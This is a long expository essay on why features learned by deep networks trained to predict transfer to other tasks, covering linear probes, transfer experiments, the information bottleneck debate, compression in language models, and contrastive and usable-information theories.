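# Why training a deep network to predict produces features that are useful for other tasks

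## What needs explaining about features learned by prediction?

A deep neural network is a function built from many layers of simple arithmetic, with adjustable numbers called weights. People usually train such a network to predict, for example, the label of a photograph or the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Each layer between the input and the prediction computes a vector, or long list of numbers, called its activations. This vector is a representation of the input. A feature is a property that someone can read from the representation, such as whether the subject of a sentence is plural.

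Engineers routinely reuse these vectors. They train a network on a large prediction task (pre-training), remove the last layer, and apply the rest to a downstream task that the network wasn't trained for and that may have few examples. If the new task then takes less data or computation to learn, or the result is better, the gain is called transfer. Transfer is surprising because the pre-training loss, the number that training reduces, depends only on the network's output probabilities. It contains no term for the activations inside the network or for any second task.

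### Encoder, head and loss

It helps to cut the network in two. The encoder f maps an input x to a vector f(x). The head holds one vector g(y) for every possible answer y and scores that answer by the inner product g(y)·f(x). These scores are the logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

p(y|x) = exp(g(y)·f(x)) / Σ exp(g(y′)·f(x)), summing over all answers y′,

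or, more briefly, p(y|x) ∝ exp(g(y)·f(x)).

In an image classifier, y is one of perhaps a thousand classes and g(y) is that class's row in the last weight matrix. In a language model, x is the text so far, y is any token in the vocabulary, and g(y) is that token's row in the output matrix. *Compositional Structures in Neural Embedding and Interaction Decompositions* (2024) applies this formula to both cases and to CLIP, a model that matches images to captions. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) also shows that the standard language-model architecture fits the formula. A theorem about the formula therefore covers both label prediction and next-token prediction.

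Three quantities describe how good the predictions are. Here p denotes the true probabilities of the answers and q denotes the network's. The entropy of p, −Σ p(y) log p(y), is the average surprise of someone who knows the true probabilities. With base-2 logarithms it is measured in bits, so a fair coin flip has an entropy of one bit and a certain outcome has an entropy of zero. The cross-entropy, −Σ p(y) log q(y), is the average surprise of someone who relies on q when the answers follow p. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p(y) log(p(y)/q(y)), is the cross-entropy minus the entropy. It is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals p.

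The pre-training loss is the cross-entropy averaged over inputs, so

loss = entropy of the answers given the inputs + average KL divergence from the true probabilities to the network's.

Suppose two continuations of a sentence are equally likely and the network gives them probabilities of 90% and 10%. The cross-entropy is about 1.74 bits, which is the sum of the data's entropy (1 bit) and the KL divergence (about 0.74 bits). Training can reduce only the KL divergence. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) uses the same identity to show that fitting a model of this form to data from another such model amounts, in expectation, to minimising the KL divergence between them. The encoder affects the loss only through the products g(y)·f(x), so two encoders that give the same products get the same loss, however else their vectors differ.

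### How training shapes the encoder

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) starts from random weights. At each step it takes a small random batch of examples, computes how the batch's loss changes with each weight, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The update is w ← w − η∇L(w), where L is the batch's loss and η is the learning rate. A typical 2014 recipe used batches of 256 images and 450,000 steps, with η starting at 0.01 and falling tenfold every 100,000 steps. Each step pulls the head's vector for the correct answer towards f(x) and pushes the other answers' vectors away. It also changes the encoder so that f(x) moves towards the correct answer's vector and away from the probability-weighted average of all the answers' vectors, and this is the only way the loss affects the features.

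Most current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps one vector per token and passes it through a stack of blocks, each of which computes an update and adds it to the vector. The running sum is called the residual stream. Inside a block, attention moves information between positions. It compares each token's vector with those of earlier tokens to get a set of weights, then adds a weighted average of what the earlier positions hold. A feedforward network then transforms each position separately. The representation f(x) is the residual stream at the final token after the last block and a rescaling. Researchers can also use the intermediate vectors from earlier in the stack as representations.

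### Measuring whether features are useful

The most direct test of whether features are useful for another task is a linear probe. The experimenter freezes the network, records its representation h for labelled examples of the downstream task, and trains a classifier softmax(Wh + b), adjusting only W and b. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network. Fine-tuning also lets SGD change the pre-trained weights on the new task. The natural baseline for both is to train the same architecture from random weights using only the downstream task's data.

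These measures can disagree. In *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018) compared all three using 16 image classifiers and 12 datasets, which gave 192 pairings. Fine-tuning beat the linear classifier in 179 pairings and beat training from scratch in 189, but some of the margins were tiny. On a dataset of car models, their best network reached 92.7% accuracy from scratch and 93.3% after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning measures how good the pre-trained weights are as a starting point, and with enough downstream data a random start may do nearly as well. The linear classifier measures the features without changing them, so it is better suited to explaining them.

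Probe results are also easy to misread, because random layers preserve much of their input and sometimes make it easier to classify. When Alain and Bengio attached probes to a small digit-recognition network before any training, the test error fell from 8% to 2% across its random layers. To account for this, researchers can run the same probe on the untrained network and credit pre-training only with the improvement.

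A probe can also learn the downstream task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, checked for this by giving every word in the vocabulary an arbitrary tag and training the probe to reproduce the tags. Linguistic knowledge doesn't help with this task, so the probe has to memorise. With features from ELMo, a 2018 language model, a linear probe for parts of speech scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the arbitrary ones. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, which is a good reason to distrust powerful probes.

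The two controls catch different errors. In the same study, a linear probe reached 96.3% on an untrained recurrent network that received ELMo's context-free word vectors, so the trained layers added less than a percentage point of accuracy. The arbitrary tags alone would not have revealed this. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task hardly resembles language, because a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but must carry a single tag in the control. That seems right, so the gap between the scores on real and arbitrary tags is better read as a check on memorisation than as a measure of linguistic knowledge.

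### Evidence that transfer occurs

The classic demonstration comes from Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* They randomly split ImageNet's 1,000 image classes into halves A and B, with about 645,000 pictures each, and trained an eight-layer network on each half. Then they copied the first n layers of the A network, froze them, put new random layers on top and trained only those on B. A network trained wholly on B reached 62.5% accuracy. Copying one or two layers from A lowered accuracy hardly at all, and copying seven lowered it by about 8 percentage points. When A held only man-made objects and B only natural ones, the seven-layer drop grew to about 25 points. Frozen random layers did far worse, with accuracy falling to near chance at three layers, although different settings might have improved their results somewhat.

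Part of the drop in accuracy came from separating layers that had adapted to each other, not from the change of classes. Yosinski and colleagues also saw accuracy fall when they froze the first four or five layers of the B network and trained new layers above them on B itself, because the new layers could not recover the fit. Once the team fine-tuned the layers borrowed from the network trained on the other 500 classes, accuracy on B's 500 classes beat the 62.5% baseline by 1.6 points on average, even though B had plenty of training data. Extra training time does not explain this gain, since networks that restarted from B's own layers and trained equally long did not show it.

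For language models, the cleanest recent measurement is in *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026), which used Pythia-6.9B, an open model with published weights from before the first training step onwards. The researchers fitted a linear probe to the final hidden state to predict whether the subject of a fragment such as "The judge by the street" was singular or plural. The probe's accuracy was 0.43 before training, slightly worse than guessing, and 1.00 at the end. Probes fitted to shuffled labels stayed below 0.56. On a second task, identifying which of two named people was about to receive a gift, the probe scored 0.92 on the untrained network, so even a perfect final score would show little about what training contributed.

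Grammatical number is closely related to next-token prediction, because the model has to choose between "is" and "are". Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) tested less closely related tasks in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*. They froze nine language models of 1 to 12 billion parameters and trained linear probes for 24 text-classification tasks in 31 languages, including sorting Swahili news and judging the sentiment of Kurdish text. Probes on the last layer's residual stream averaged between 55.5% and 61.5%, depending on the model. Probes on a normalisation step about 60% of the way through the network did better in all nine models, averaging between 57.6% and 64.2%, though the researchers chose that step after seeing the test scores. Probes at that depth in the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model matched GritLM-7B, which was the second-best dedicated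 text-embedding model when the benchmark came out.

In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) also found that middle layers had an advantage on 32 text-embedding tasks. This makes the usefulness of learned features harder to explain because, as Alain and Bengio pointed out, cross-entropy puts direct pressure only on the last layer. Whatever a linear classifier can read from earlier layers is a by-product, and in language models these by-products include some of the best features for other tasks.

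### Three bits

A toy example shows that an encoder can discard information about its input without increasing the loss. The input is three independent fair bits, b₁, b₂ and b₃, each written as +1 or −1, and the label is b₁. The three-bit encoder outputs (b₁, b₂, b₃), and the one-bit encoder outputs (b₁, 0, 0). Both use the same head, which has the vector (c, 0, 0) for the answer +1 and (−c, 0, 0) for −1.

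The two networks now make identical predictions on all eight inputs. Each assigns the correct label a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−2c)), so each has a loss of log(1 + e^(−2c)). This loss is below 0.0001 bits at c = 5 and approaches zero as c grows. The input determines the label, so the entropy term is zero and zero is the lowest loss any network could reach.

The downstream task is to name the second bit. On the three-bit encoder, a linear probe that reads the second coordinate is always right. The one-bit encoder produces the same vector whether b₂ is +1 or −1, so no probe, linear or not, can do better than chance. The pre-training loss does not favor either encoder. The same freedom exists outside toy examples. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) constructs pairs of softmax models with nearly equal predictions and very different representations.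 Yet the experiments on ImageNet and on language models suggest that real pre-training tends to produce encoders more like the three-bit one. There are three kinds of explanation for this.

One kind of explanation looks to the data and the objective. Real prediction tasks may require more information than "name the first bit" does. If the label were the whole triple, with eight classes, the one-bit encoder would have to guess among four equally likely answers and would incur two bits of loss on every example. An explanation of this kind has to show that predicting well on real images or text requires certain information, and that downstream tasks depend on that same information. It also has to account for features that go beyond what the prediction task requires.

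The two encoders also differ in mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about another. Both share one bit with the label, but the three-bit encoder shares three bits with the input and the one-bit encoder only one. A theory that credits useful features to compression, the discarding of whatever is irrelevant to the label, therefore favours the one-bit encoder, which fails downstream. Such a theory must be able to identify which of the surplus bits are worth keeping, and in what form. An encoder that output b₁, b₃ and the product b₁b₂ would lose no information, yet no linear probe could recover b₂ from its output without error. Form matters in real networks too. Later layers cannot add information about the label, but when Alain and Bengio probed a 50-layer image classifier, the error fell from 94% near the input to 31% near the output.

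The last family of explanations appeals to the training procedure. Many encoders fit the data equally well, and SGD may favour some of them, a tendency called implicit bias. A network with random weights will usually pass some trace of all three bits through its layers, and gradient descent on b₁ may do little to erase the other two. That would explain why b₂ survives, but not why training so often makes features more useful than they were at the start. To be the main explanation, this account has to predict which encoder training will reach, and experiments have to show that changing the procedure without changing the loss affects how well the features transfer.

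## Do useful features arise because training compresses the input?

There is only weak evidence that features become useful for other tasks because training discards parts of the input. A popular explanation of transfer is that a network that compresses its data to the essentials has found structure that other tasks also need. This explanation is hard to judge because "compression" can mean three things. A good predictor lets someone store its data in few bits. A representation can discard parts of the input that don't help with the prediction. And a model can have a short description, such as a small program. Of these, only discarding input is directly about features.

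### Short codes and short models

Arithmetic coding turns any predictor into a lossless compressor. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, illustrate it with the string "AIXI". The coding program divides the interval from 0 to 1 among the possible first letters in proportion to their predicted probabilities. The letter A gets the piece from 0 to 0.45. The program then divides this piece among the possible second letters in the same way, and the letter I, which has a probability of 0.6 after A, gets the part from 0.09 to 0.36. When the string ends, the program writes a binary fraction that lies inside the last piece. A receiver with the same predictor can repeat the divisions and recover the string.

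The width of the last piece is the product of all the predicted probabilities, and picking out a piece of width w takes about −log₂ w bits. The code is therefore within about two bits of

Σ −log₂ q(token | earlier tokens),

which is the language model's loss summed over the text. A lower loss means a shorter code, as *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) also points out. The KL divergence is the average number of bits wasted per token.

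Delétang and colleagues used Chinchilla 70B, a language model trained mainly on text, to compress a gigabyte of small greyscale image patches and a gigabyte of recorded speech. It reduced the images to 43.4% of their original size and the speech to 16.4%. PNG, an image format, reduced the images to 58.5%, and FLAC, an audio format, reduced the speech to 30.3%. Chinchilla's result looks like transfer, but a model that compresses one kind of data well won't necessarily compress another well. A transformer with 3.2 million weights, trained only on Wikipedia, reduced a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 17.0% of its original size but expanded the images to 215.8%.

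Code length also can't distinguish networks that make the same predictions, such as those with the one-bit and three-bit encoders from the previous section.

These compression rates leave out the size of the model, which the receiver also needs. Llama 2 7B reduces the gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9%, but its weights take up about 14 gigabytes. When Delétang and colleagues counted them, the total came to 1,408.9% of the original, against 32.3% for the ordinary compression program gzip. The weights have a fixed size, so they would matter less with more data. The sender can also transmit the training script instead of the weights, and the receiver then trains the same network on each stretch of data as it arrives. The total size is then the script plus the losses added up during training, so even a network with billions of weights can have a short description.

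Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has argued that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality that produced it. Encoding the training text in few bits isn't enough to support this, because a huge lookup table could memorise the text and encode it in almost no bits. The argument also depends on the model being much smaller than its data. Such a model can't memorise everything, so it has to exploit regularities, which come from whatever produced the text. This is plausible for current models. The smallest OLMo2 model, for example, has a few gigabytes of weights and was trained on 4 trillion tokens. But a small model could still rely on many shallow regularities without understanding what produced the text. Sutskever's argument also doesn't require the network to discard its input.

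### The information bottleneck

The claim about discarding has its own theory, called the information bottleneck. Let X be the input, Y the label and Z the representation, f(X). The mutual information between the input and the representation is

I(X;Z) = H(X) − H(X|Z),

where H(X) is the entropy of the input and H(X|Z) is the uncertainty about the input that remains once Z is known. I(Y;Z) is the same quantity for the label. A layer that sees only the previous layer can't have more information about the input or the label than that layer had. This rule is the data processing inequality.

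A representation is sufficient if it keeps everything the input reveals about the label, so that I(Y;Z) = I(X;Y). The input is trivially sufficient for itself. Statisticians therefore look for a minimal sufficient representation, which keeps as little else as possible. Compact ones exist only for special distributions, so in 1999 Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek proposed a trade-off instead: choose the representation that minimises

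I(X;Z) − βI(Y;Z).

The number β sets how many bits about the input a bit about the label is worth. For the three-bit example, where the label is b₁, both terms are easy to compute:

| Encoder output | I(X;Z) | I(Y;Z) | Objective | Best accuracy on b₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (b₁, b₂, b₃) | 3 bits | 1 bit | 3 − β | 100% |
| (b₁, 0, 0) | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 − β | 50% |
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 | 50% |

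The one-bit encoder's objective is two bits lower than the three-bit encoder's for every value of β. When β is above 1, no encoder can do better than the one-bit encoder. The data processing inequality makes I(X;Z) at least as large as I(Y;Z), so the objective is at least (1 − β)I(Y;Z), and I(Y;Z) is at most one bit because the label contains only one bit. When β is below 1, the objective is lowest for an encoder that outputs nothing. In both cases, the encoder that minimizes the objective fails the second-bit task.

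Predicting real labels takes more than one bit, as predicting the whole triple would, but b₂ then survives because the label requires it, not because the encoder compresses. Compression can only remove information. It may still help a downstream task by removing irrelevant information, so that a probe needs fewer examples, but only if that information is irrelevant to both tasks. Mutual information also doesn't measure how easily a probe can read what remains, which the next section discusses.

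### The dispute over two phases

Whether networks compress in this way is a separate question, and it led to a long dispute. Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015), in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, argued that each layer should keep information about the label and discard the rest. They relied on a bound in which the gap between performance on training data and on new data grows with the effective number of distinct representations, about 2 to the power I(X;Z). "Compression is thus necessary for generalization," they concluded. By generalisation they meant good performance on new examples of the same task, and their argument did not cover transfer to other tasks.

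Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby ran the famous experiment two years later, in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017). They trained small networks to classify all 4,096 patterns of twelve binary inputs into two classes. Each neuron applied tanh, an S-shaped function that flattens out at −1 and 1. To estimate mutual information, they sorted each neuron's output into 30 equal bins and counted how often each combination occurred. They repeated the experiment with 50 random sets of starting weights.

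The estimates showed two phases. For a few hundred passes through the data, the layers gained information about the label. Then, over thousands of passes, they lost information about the input. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed the loss to the randomness of SGD. Once the error is small, the gradient differences between batches are larger than the average gradient, and the weights wander at random among settings that fit the data. They believed this largely explained why deep networks don't overfit. But when they trained on only 5% of the patterns, the second phase also removed much of the information about the label.

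Saxe, Bansal and colleagues repeated the experiment and changed the activation function in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2019, updated from a 2018 conference paper). With tanh they saw both phases. With ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged, the estimated information about the input only rose. They explained the difference with a single neuron. As its weight grows, tanh pushes its outputs toward −1 or 1, so nearly all of them land in two of the 30 bins and the estimate falls to about one bit. ReLU has no upper limit, so its positive outputs keep spreading out.

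"On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning" also tests whether the randomness of SGD causes compression and whether compression improves generalisation. Tanh networks compressed their inputs just as much when trained by gradient descent on the full dataset, which has no randomness from batches. Tanh networks trained on 30% of the data compressed and still overfitted, while some linear networks generalised well without compressing. The paper also describes a linear network given 30 inputs that mattered for the task and 70 that didn't. Its information about the 70 irrelevant inputs rose and then fell, while its total information about the input showed no compression, so the network lost irrelevant information during fitting rather than in a later phase.

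A deeper objection is that the rise and fall in the earlier plots came from the bins used to estimate mutual information. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) showed in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* that the true mutual information can't fall during training if the network has no noise and uses a strictly increasing activation such as tanh. For continuous inputs it is infinite. For 4,096 equally likely patterns it stays at 12 bits for almost any choice of weights, because different patterns produce at least slightly different vectors.

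Goldfeld and colleagues made mutual information meaningful by adding a little noise to every hidden neuron. Its value then depended on how distinguishable the vectors for different inputs remained despite the noise. Mutual information fell when inputs of the same class moved close together, and the binned estimate tracked the same clustering in networks without noise. Image classifiers can take this clustering so far that a class nearly collapses to a point, which matters for transfer. When the team constrained the weights so that the neurons rarely reached the flat parts of tanh, the compression almost disappeared. The constrained network reached 98% test accuracy, compared with 97% for the network that compressed.

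Goldfeld and colleagues also corrected the critics on one point by showing that an activation function that flattens out is only one way to produce clustering. They constructed a small network that could compress with a leaky version of ReLU, which never flattens out, and they also observed compression in a purely linear network.

During the public review of the 2018 paper, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby replied that the critics had estimated mutual information incorrectly, and they produced a ReLU network with both phases (recounted in Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen, *Information Bottleneck*, 2021). Saxe and colleagues tried two more estimators and still found no compression in their own network. Later evidence for compression came from *Visualizing Information Bottleneck through Variational Inference* (2022), which reports both phases in a ReLU network that classified handwritten digits.

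Binning also has a conceptual defence, because it amounts to adding noise. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby wrote in 2017 that mutual information reveals little about a noiseless function and that adding a little noise fixes this. Saxe and colleagues answered that the networks in question contain no such noise, in training or in use, so the analyst chooses how much to add. Two linear networks can compute exactly the same function and still get different mutual information scores.

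Lorenzen and colleagues trained networks whose neurons could take only 256 values, so they could calculate mutual information exactly instead of estimating it. On the original 4,096 patterns, the output layer compressed in every case. The last hidden layer also compressed with tanh, but no hidden layer compressed with ReLU. On handwritten digits, a ReLU network with a two-neuron hidden layer compressed slightly and reached about 90% accuracy, while wider networks lost almost no information and exceeded 95%. Of the 21 earlier studies that Lorenzen and colleagues sort by outcome, six found a compression phase, six didn't, and nine had mixed results.

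The compression phase occurs in some networks, but it depends on the architecture and isn't necessary for good performance. *A Critical Review of Information Bottleneck Theory and its Applications* (Alomrani, 2021) notes that invertible networks perform very well even though their layers can't lose any information about the input.

### Compression in large language models

All of these experiments used small networks. Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, extended the analysis to language models with billions of weights, for which ordinary binning needs too much memory. Their soft-entropy estimator works as follows:

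1. Rescale each activation vector to length one, so that only its direction counts.
2. Draw 100 random reference directions and measure how closely the vector aligns with each.
3. Turn the alignments into 100 weights that add up to one, using a softmax.
4. Average the weights over many tokens and compute the entropy of the result, which shows how widely the vectors spread.
5. Subtract the average entropy among tokens that share a label, and average over layers.

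The result estimates how much information the representation carries about the label. If the vectors for "cat" all point in one direction while vectors in general point in many, the representation carries a lot of information about which token the model is processing.

Long contexts rarely repeat, so labeling each input with the whole text so far would leave nothing to average. Conklin and colleagues instead use the last one, two, three or four tokens as the label, a shortcut called n-gram back-off, and shorten the text that follows in the same way. They call I(X;Z) complexity and I(Y;Z) expressivity, and define optimality as expressivity divided by complexity. Optimality equals 1 at their bound on compression.

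That bound may be loose because, as the paper acknowledges, the true information bottleneck limit may require more complexity than expressivity. The bound can also fail when the context is shortened. A vector computed from the whole text can hold more information about the next token than about the last one, so the data processing inequality no longer keeps the ratio below 1.

The main result comes from OLMo2 7B, an open model whose intermediate versions are published. On 10,000 samples of web text, information about both the current token and the next token rose early in training. As the loss levelled off, information about the current token fell, information about the next token held steady, and the ratio between them moved towards 1. With labels of three or four tokens, both quantities fell in the later phase, but the ratio came closer to 1. This pattern resembles the two phases reported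 in 2017.

The 32-billion-parameter OLMo2 followed the same path, but the 1-billion-parameter model expanded and then drifted slowly away from the bound. In the Pythia family, by contrast, the smaller model (1.4 billion parameters) compressed, while the larger one (6.9 billion) was still expanding late in training. Conklin and colleagues suggest that the larger Pythia model was undertrained, since it saw only about 7.5% as many tokens as the OLMo2 models. Yet He and colleagues' linear probe could read grammatical number perfectly from this larger model after training, so at least one useful feature emerged without a clear compression phase.

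Conklin and colleagues also compared 47 open models on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and instruction following. With single-token labels, average performance correlated positively with optimality (r = 0.52), negatively with complexity (r = −0.38) and hardly at all with expressivity (r = 0.08). Optimality didn't predict instruction following (r = 0.07).

The paper's strongest correlation, r = 0.76, uses the mutual information between the representation and a label that records whether human raters preferred or rejected a response. This measures how much information about human preferences a model has kept. Because it doesn't measure how much the model has discarded, the correlation isn't evidence for compression.

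Even the correlation of 0.52 needs careful interpretation. In better models, a smaller share of the information was about the current token and a larger share was about the tokens before it. That looks more like replacing word identity with context than like forgetting. The benchmarks also score a model's answers, not whether its frozen features are useful for a new task.

The correlation between the ratio and benchmark scores may not be causal. The 47 models differ in their data, training recipe and later tuning, and models from one family share much of all three. Better data could improve both the benchmark scores and the ratio without either affecting the other. Conklin and colleagues adjusted their correlations for parameter count, but not for these other differences. A causal test would change how much a network compresses while holding its loss fixed, and measure whether transfer changes.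 Among these studies, the closest to such a test is Goldfeld and colleagues' use of a weight constraint on their small network. The constraint removed the compression without hurting performance on the original task, but they tested no other tasks.

### Information that survives to the output

If training made networks discard whatever the task doesn't need, little of it should remain in the last layer. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What do your logits know?* on three models that take images and text. They showed each model a picture and asked for a one-word answer to whether it contained a certain object. A perfect bottleneck would keep only one bit, the yes-or-no answer. They then trained linear probes to recover other facts about the picture from the hidden states and from the logits of the first word.

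In ordinary photographs, one of the facts probed was whether a person was present when the model was asked about something else. For Qwen3-VL-8B, a probe on the best hidden layer was right 94% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. A probe on the two largest logits, which correspond to "yes" and "no", was right exactly 50% of the time, but accuracy rose to 92% with several hundred logits. In computer-generated scenes, a probe on the best hidden layer estimated the number of other objects with an average error of 0.6, compared with 2.0 for the baseline.

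The logit results matter most here because each logit is the inner product g(y)·f(x), so anything a linear probe can read from a set of logits, it can also read from the final representation f(x). The last layer therefore still encodes information about the person linearly, one step before the model answers a question about something else.

This is compatible with what Conklin and colleagues measured. An estimator with 100 reference directions captures how vectors spread overall, and small differences between them barely affect it, but a probe can detect those differences. A model's vectors can therefore become more clustered during training while a probe can still read the details that a downstream task needs.

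The person is irrelevant to the question, but the model was trained on more than that question, and a user might ask about the person next, so it would be unfair to call the surviving details a simple failure of the bottleneck. Fedzechkina and colleagues point out that it is unclear what Y should be for a general-purpose model. If Y covers everything someone might later ask, very little of a picture is irrelevant, and the theory no longer predicts much about what a network will discard.

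## What kind of information makes a representation useful?

A representation is useful for a task when a simple predictor can use the information in it. The amount of information can't be what matters, because by that measure no encoder improves on the raw input. Mutual information has two properties that lead to this conclusion. If r is an invertible function, anyone who knows r(Z) can work out Z, and the reverse, so

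I(Y; r(Z)) = I(Y; Z).

No encoder f can increase the information that an input X carries about a label Y, since I(Y; f(X)) ≤ I(Y; X) by the data processing inequality. The pixels of a photograph therefore hold at least as much information about any downstream label as the last layer of the best image classifier does. A reversibly scrambled copy of the pixels holds exactly as much as the original.

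The three-bit example makes the problem concrete. Suppose an encoder outputs (b₁, b₂b₃, b₃). With bits written as +1 and −1, the product b₂b₃ is the exclusive-or (XOR) of the two bits, so it records whether they differ. Multiplying the second output by the third gives back b₂, so all three bits survive. Now fit a linear regression that predicts b₂ from the three outputs. The outputs are uncorrelated with one another, so each weight depends only on how that output correlates with b₂:

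E[b₂·b₁] = 0, E[b₂·b₂b₃] = E[b₃] = 0, E[b₂·b₃] = 0.

Every weight is zero, and the regression explains none of the variance of b₂. A linear rule with a threshold can do a little better, but it can get at most three of the four combinations of b₂ and b₃ right.

### Learning by maximising mutual information

Even so, some successful methods train encoders to maximise mutual information. The best known comes from van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*. In their speech experiments, an encoder turns every 10 milliseconds of sound into a vector, and a second network summarises the past in a context vector c. The model then has to pick the true future sound x out of N candidates, the rest of which are random samples from the data. It gives each candidate a score s(x,c) = exp(z·Wc), where z is the candidate's encoding and W is a learned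 matrix. The loss, called InfoNCE, is

L = −E log [ s(x,c) / Σ s(xⱼ,c) ], summing over all N candidates.

This is the same softmax cross-entropy as in label prediction, with candidates in place of classes. It is lowest when s(x,c) is proportional to p(x|c)/p(x), the factor by which the context makes x more likely. It also gives a lower bound on mutual information:

I(x;c) ≥ log N − L.

The bound follows in four steps:

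1. Each of the N positions is equally likely to hold the true candidate, so the initial uncertainty about its position is log N.
2. A cross-entropy is never below the corresponding entropy. L is therefore at least the uncertainty that remains once someone has seen the candidates and the context.
3. It follows that log N − L is at most the information that the candidates and the context together give about the position.
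4. The candidates alone give none, because without the context the true one looks like the others. The information must come from the dependence between the context and the true candidate, so it can't exceed I(x;c).

Van den Oord and colleagues use a different derivation. They replace the sum over the wrong candidates with its average, an approximation that becomes more accurate as N grows. In both derivations, lowering the loss raises a lower bound on mutual information. That bound cannot exceed log N, however much information the two signals share.

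A linear probe on the features was 64.6% accurate at identifying which of 41 speech sounds was being spoken, compared with 27.6% for an untrained network and 74.6% for a network trained on the labels. The model that produced these features predicted twelve steps ahead. A model that predicted only two steps ahead reached 28.5%, even though neighbouring moments of speech share much more information than distant ones. So the amount of shared information doesn't explain how useful the features are.

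### Testing the mutual information explanation

Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues (2019) tested the explanation directly in *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning*. They cut pictures of handwritten digits in half and trained one encoder on the top halves and another on the bottom halves to maximise a lower bound on the mutual information between their representations. Then they fitted a linear probe to classify the digit from the representation of the top half. For comparison, a linear classifier on the raw pixels of the top half scored about 85%, and small networks trained on the labels scored about 94%. With batches of 128 pictures, the InfoNCE bound could be at most log 128 ≈ 4.85 nats, or 7 bits.

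One experiment used encoders that were invertible by design, so the mutual information between the two representations was the same for any weights and training could not increase it. Yet the estimate of mutual information rose during training, and probe accuracy rose with it, above the level of raw pixels. Another encoder of the same invertible design was trained to make the digits as hard as possible for a linear classifier to identify. A new linear probe on that encoder did worse than one on raw pixels, although the encoder had lost no information. Features with the same mutual information can therefore be better or worse than the raw input.

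When the encoders could lose information, training moved them away from the maximum of shared information. Tschannen and colleagues added the same random noise to both halves of each picture, so that the noise counted as shared information. They started the encoder close to a function that copies its input. During training, probe accuracy rose and the encoder became steadily harder to invert, which suggests that it was suppressing the noise. In this case, discarding input went together with better features, even though the objective nominally rewarded keeping it.

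If mutual information made features useful, tighter bounds on it should also give better features. How tight a bound can be depends on the critic, the function that scores pairs of vectors. The team compared the simple critic z·Wc with two critics that contained small neural networks of about 40,000 weights each. InfoNCE came close to its ceiling with all three, so the team used another lower bound, NWJ, to compare them. The simple critic gave the lowest NWJ value but the best features, while a network critic that took both vectors together as input gave a higher value but features barely better than raw pixels.

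They also held the bound fixed, at 2 or 4 nats, and changed the encoder. A convolutional encoder with 220,000 weights clearly beat a fully connected one with 238,000, although the two did equally well when trained on labels. These are small experiments on half-digits, and the size of each effect may not carry over to large models. Still, the invertible encoders kept equal information but produced features that were not equally useful, which is enough to show that the amount of information alone doesn't determine how useful features are.

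The InfoNCE bound assumes that the wrong candidates are independent samples. In experiments on speech, van den Oord and colleagues broke this assumption by drawing the wrong candidates from the same speaker as the true one, and got slightly better features (65.5%, against 64.6% with mixed speakers).

Tschannen and colleagues suggest that these methods work by pulling the vectors of matching pairs together and pushing the others apart. This would explain why the simple critic did best. A powerful critic can match pairs even when the encoder's output is tangled, so training does little to untangle it. With a simple critic, the encoder must produce untangled output for the pairs to be matched.

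### Information that an observer can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, build the observer's limits into the definition of information. Start by choosing a predictive family V, the set of predictors that the observer may use. Each predictor f takes an input x, or no input (written ∅), and returns probabilities for Y. The family must also let the observer ignore the input. The remaining uncertainty is the lowest average loss that any member of the family can reach:

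H_V(Y|X) = inf E[−log f[x](y)], over all f in V.

H_V(Y|∅) is the same quantity without an input. The predictive V-information from X to Y is the difference:

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X).

If V contains every possible predictor, this is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear regressions with Gaussian errors of a fixed size, it is the variance of Y that a linear regression explains. For classification, a natural choice for V is the set of linear softmax classifiers, which is the set a linear probe searches. The table applies these definitions to the three-bit example, with b₂ as the target.

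| Encoder output | Mutual information with b₂ | V-information about b₂ (linear classifiers) | Variance of b₂ explained (linear regression) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (b₁, b₂, b₃) | 1 bit | 1 bit | 100% |
| (b₁, b₂b₃, b₃) | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0% |
| (b₁, 0, 0) | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0% |

The middle row is zero, even though a threshold rule gets 75% of cases right, because V-information scores the probabilities a classifier assigns. A linear classifier that is confident about three of the combinations loses more on the fourth than it gains on those three, so its best option is to give both answers a probability of 50%.

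Computation can create usable information in this sense. If we add a layer that multiplies the second and third outputs of the XOR encoder, b₂ becomes a separate coordinate. The V-information rises from zero bits to one, while the mutual information stays at one bit. This doesn't violate the data processing inequality, which applies to observers who could have done the multiplication themselves. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. It contains all the information in the original text, but an observer who can't break the code can use almost none of it until someone decrypts it.

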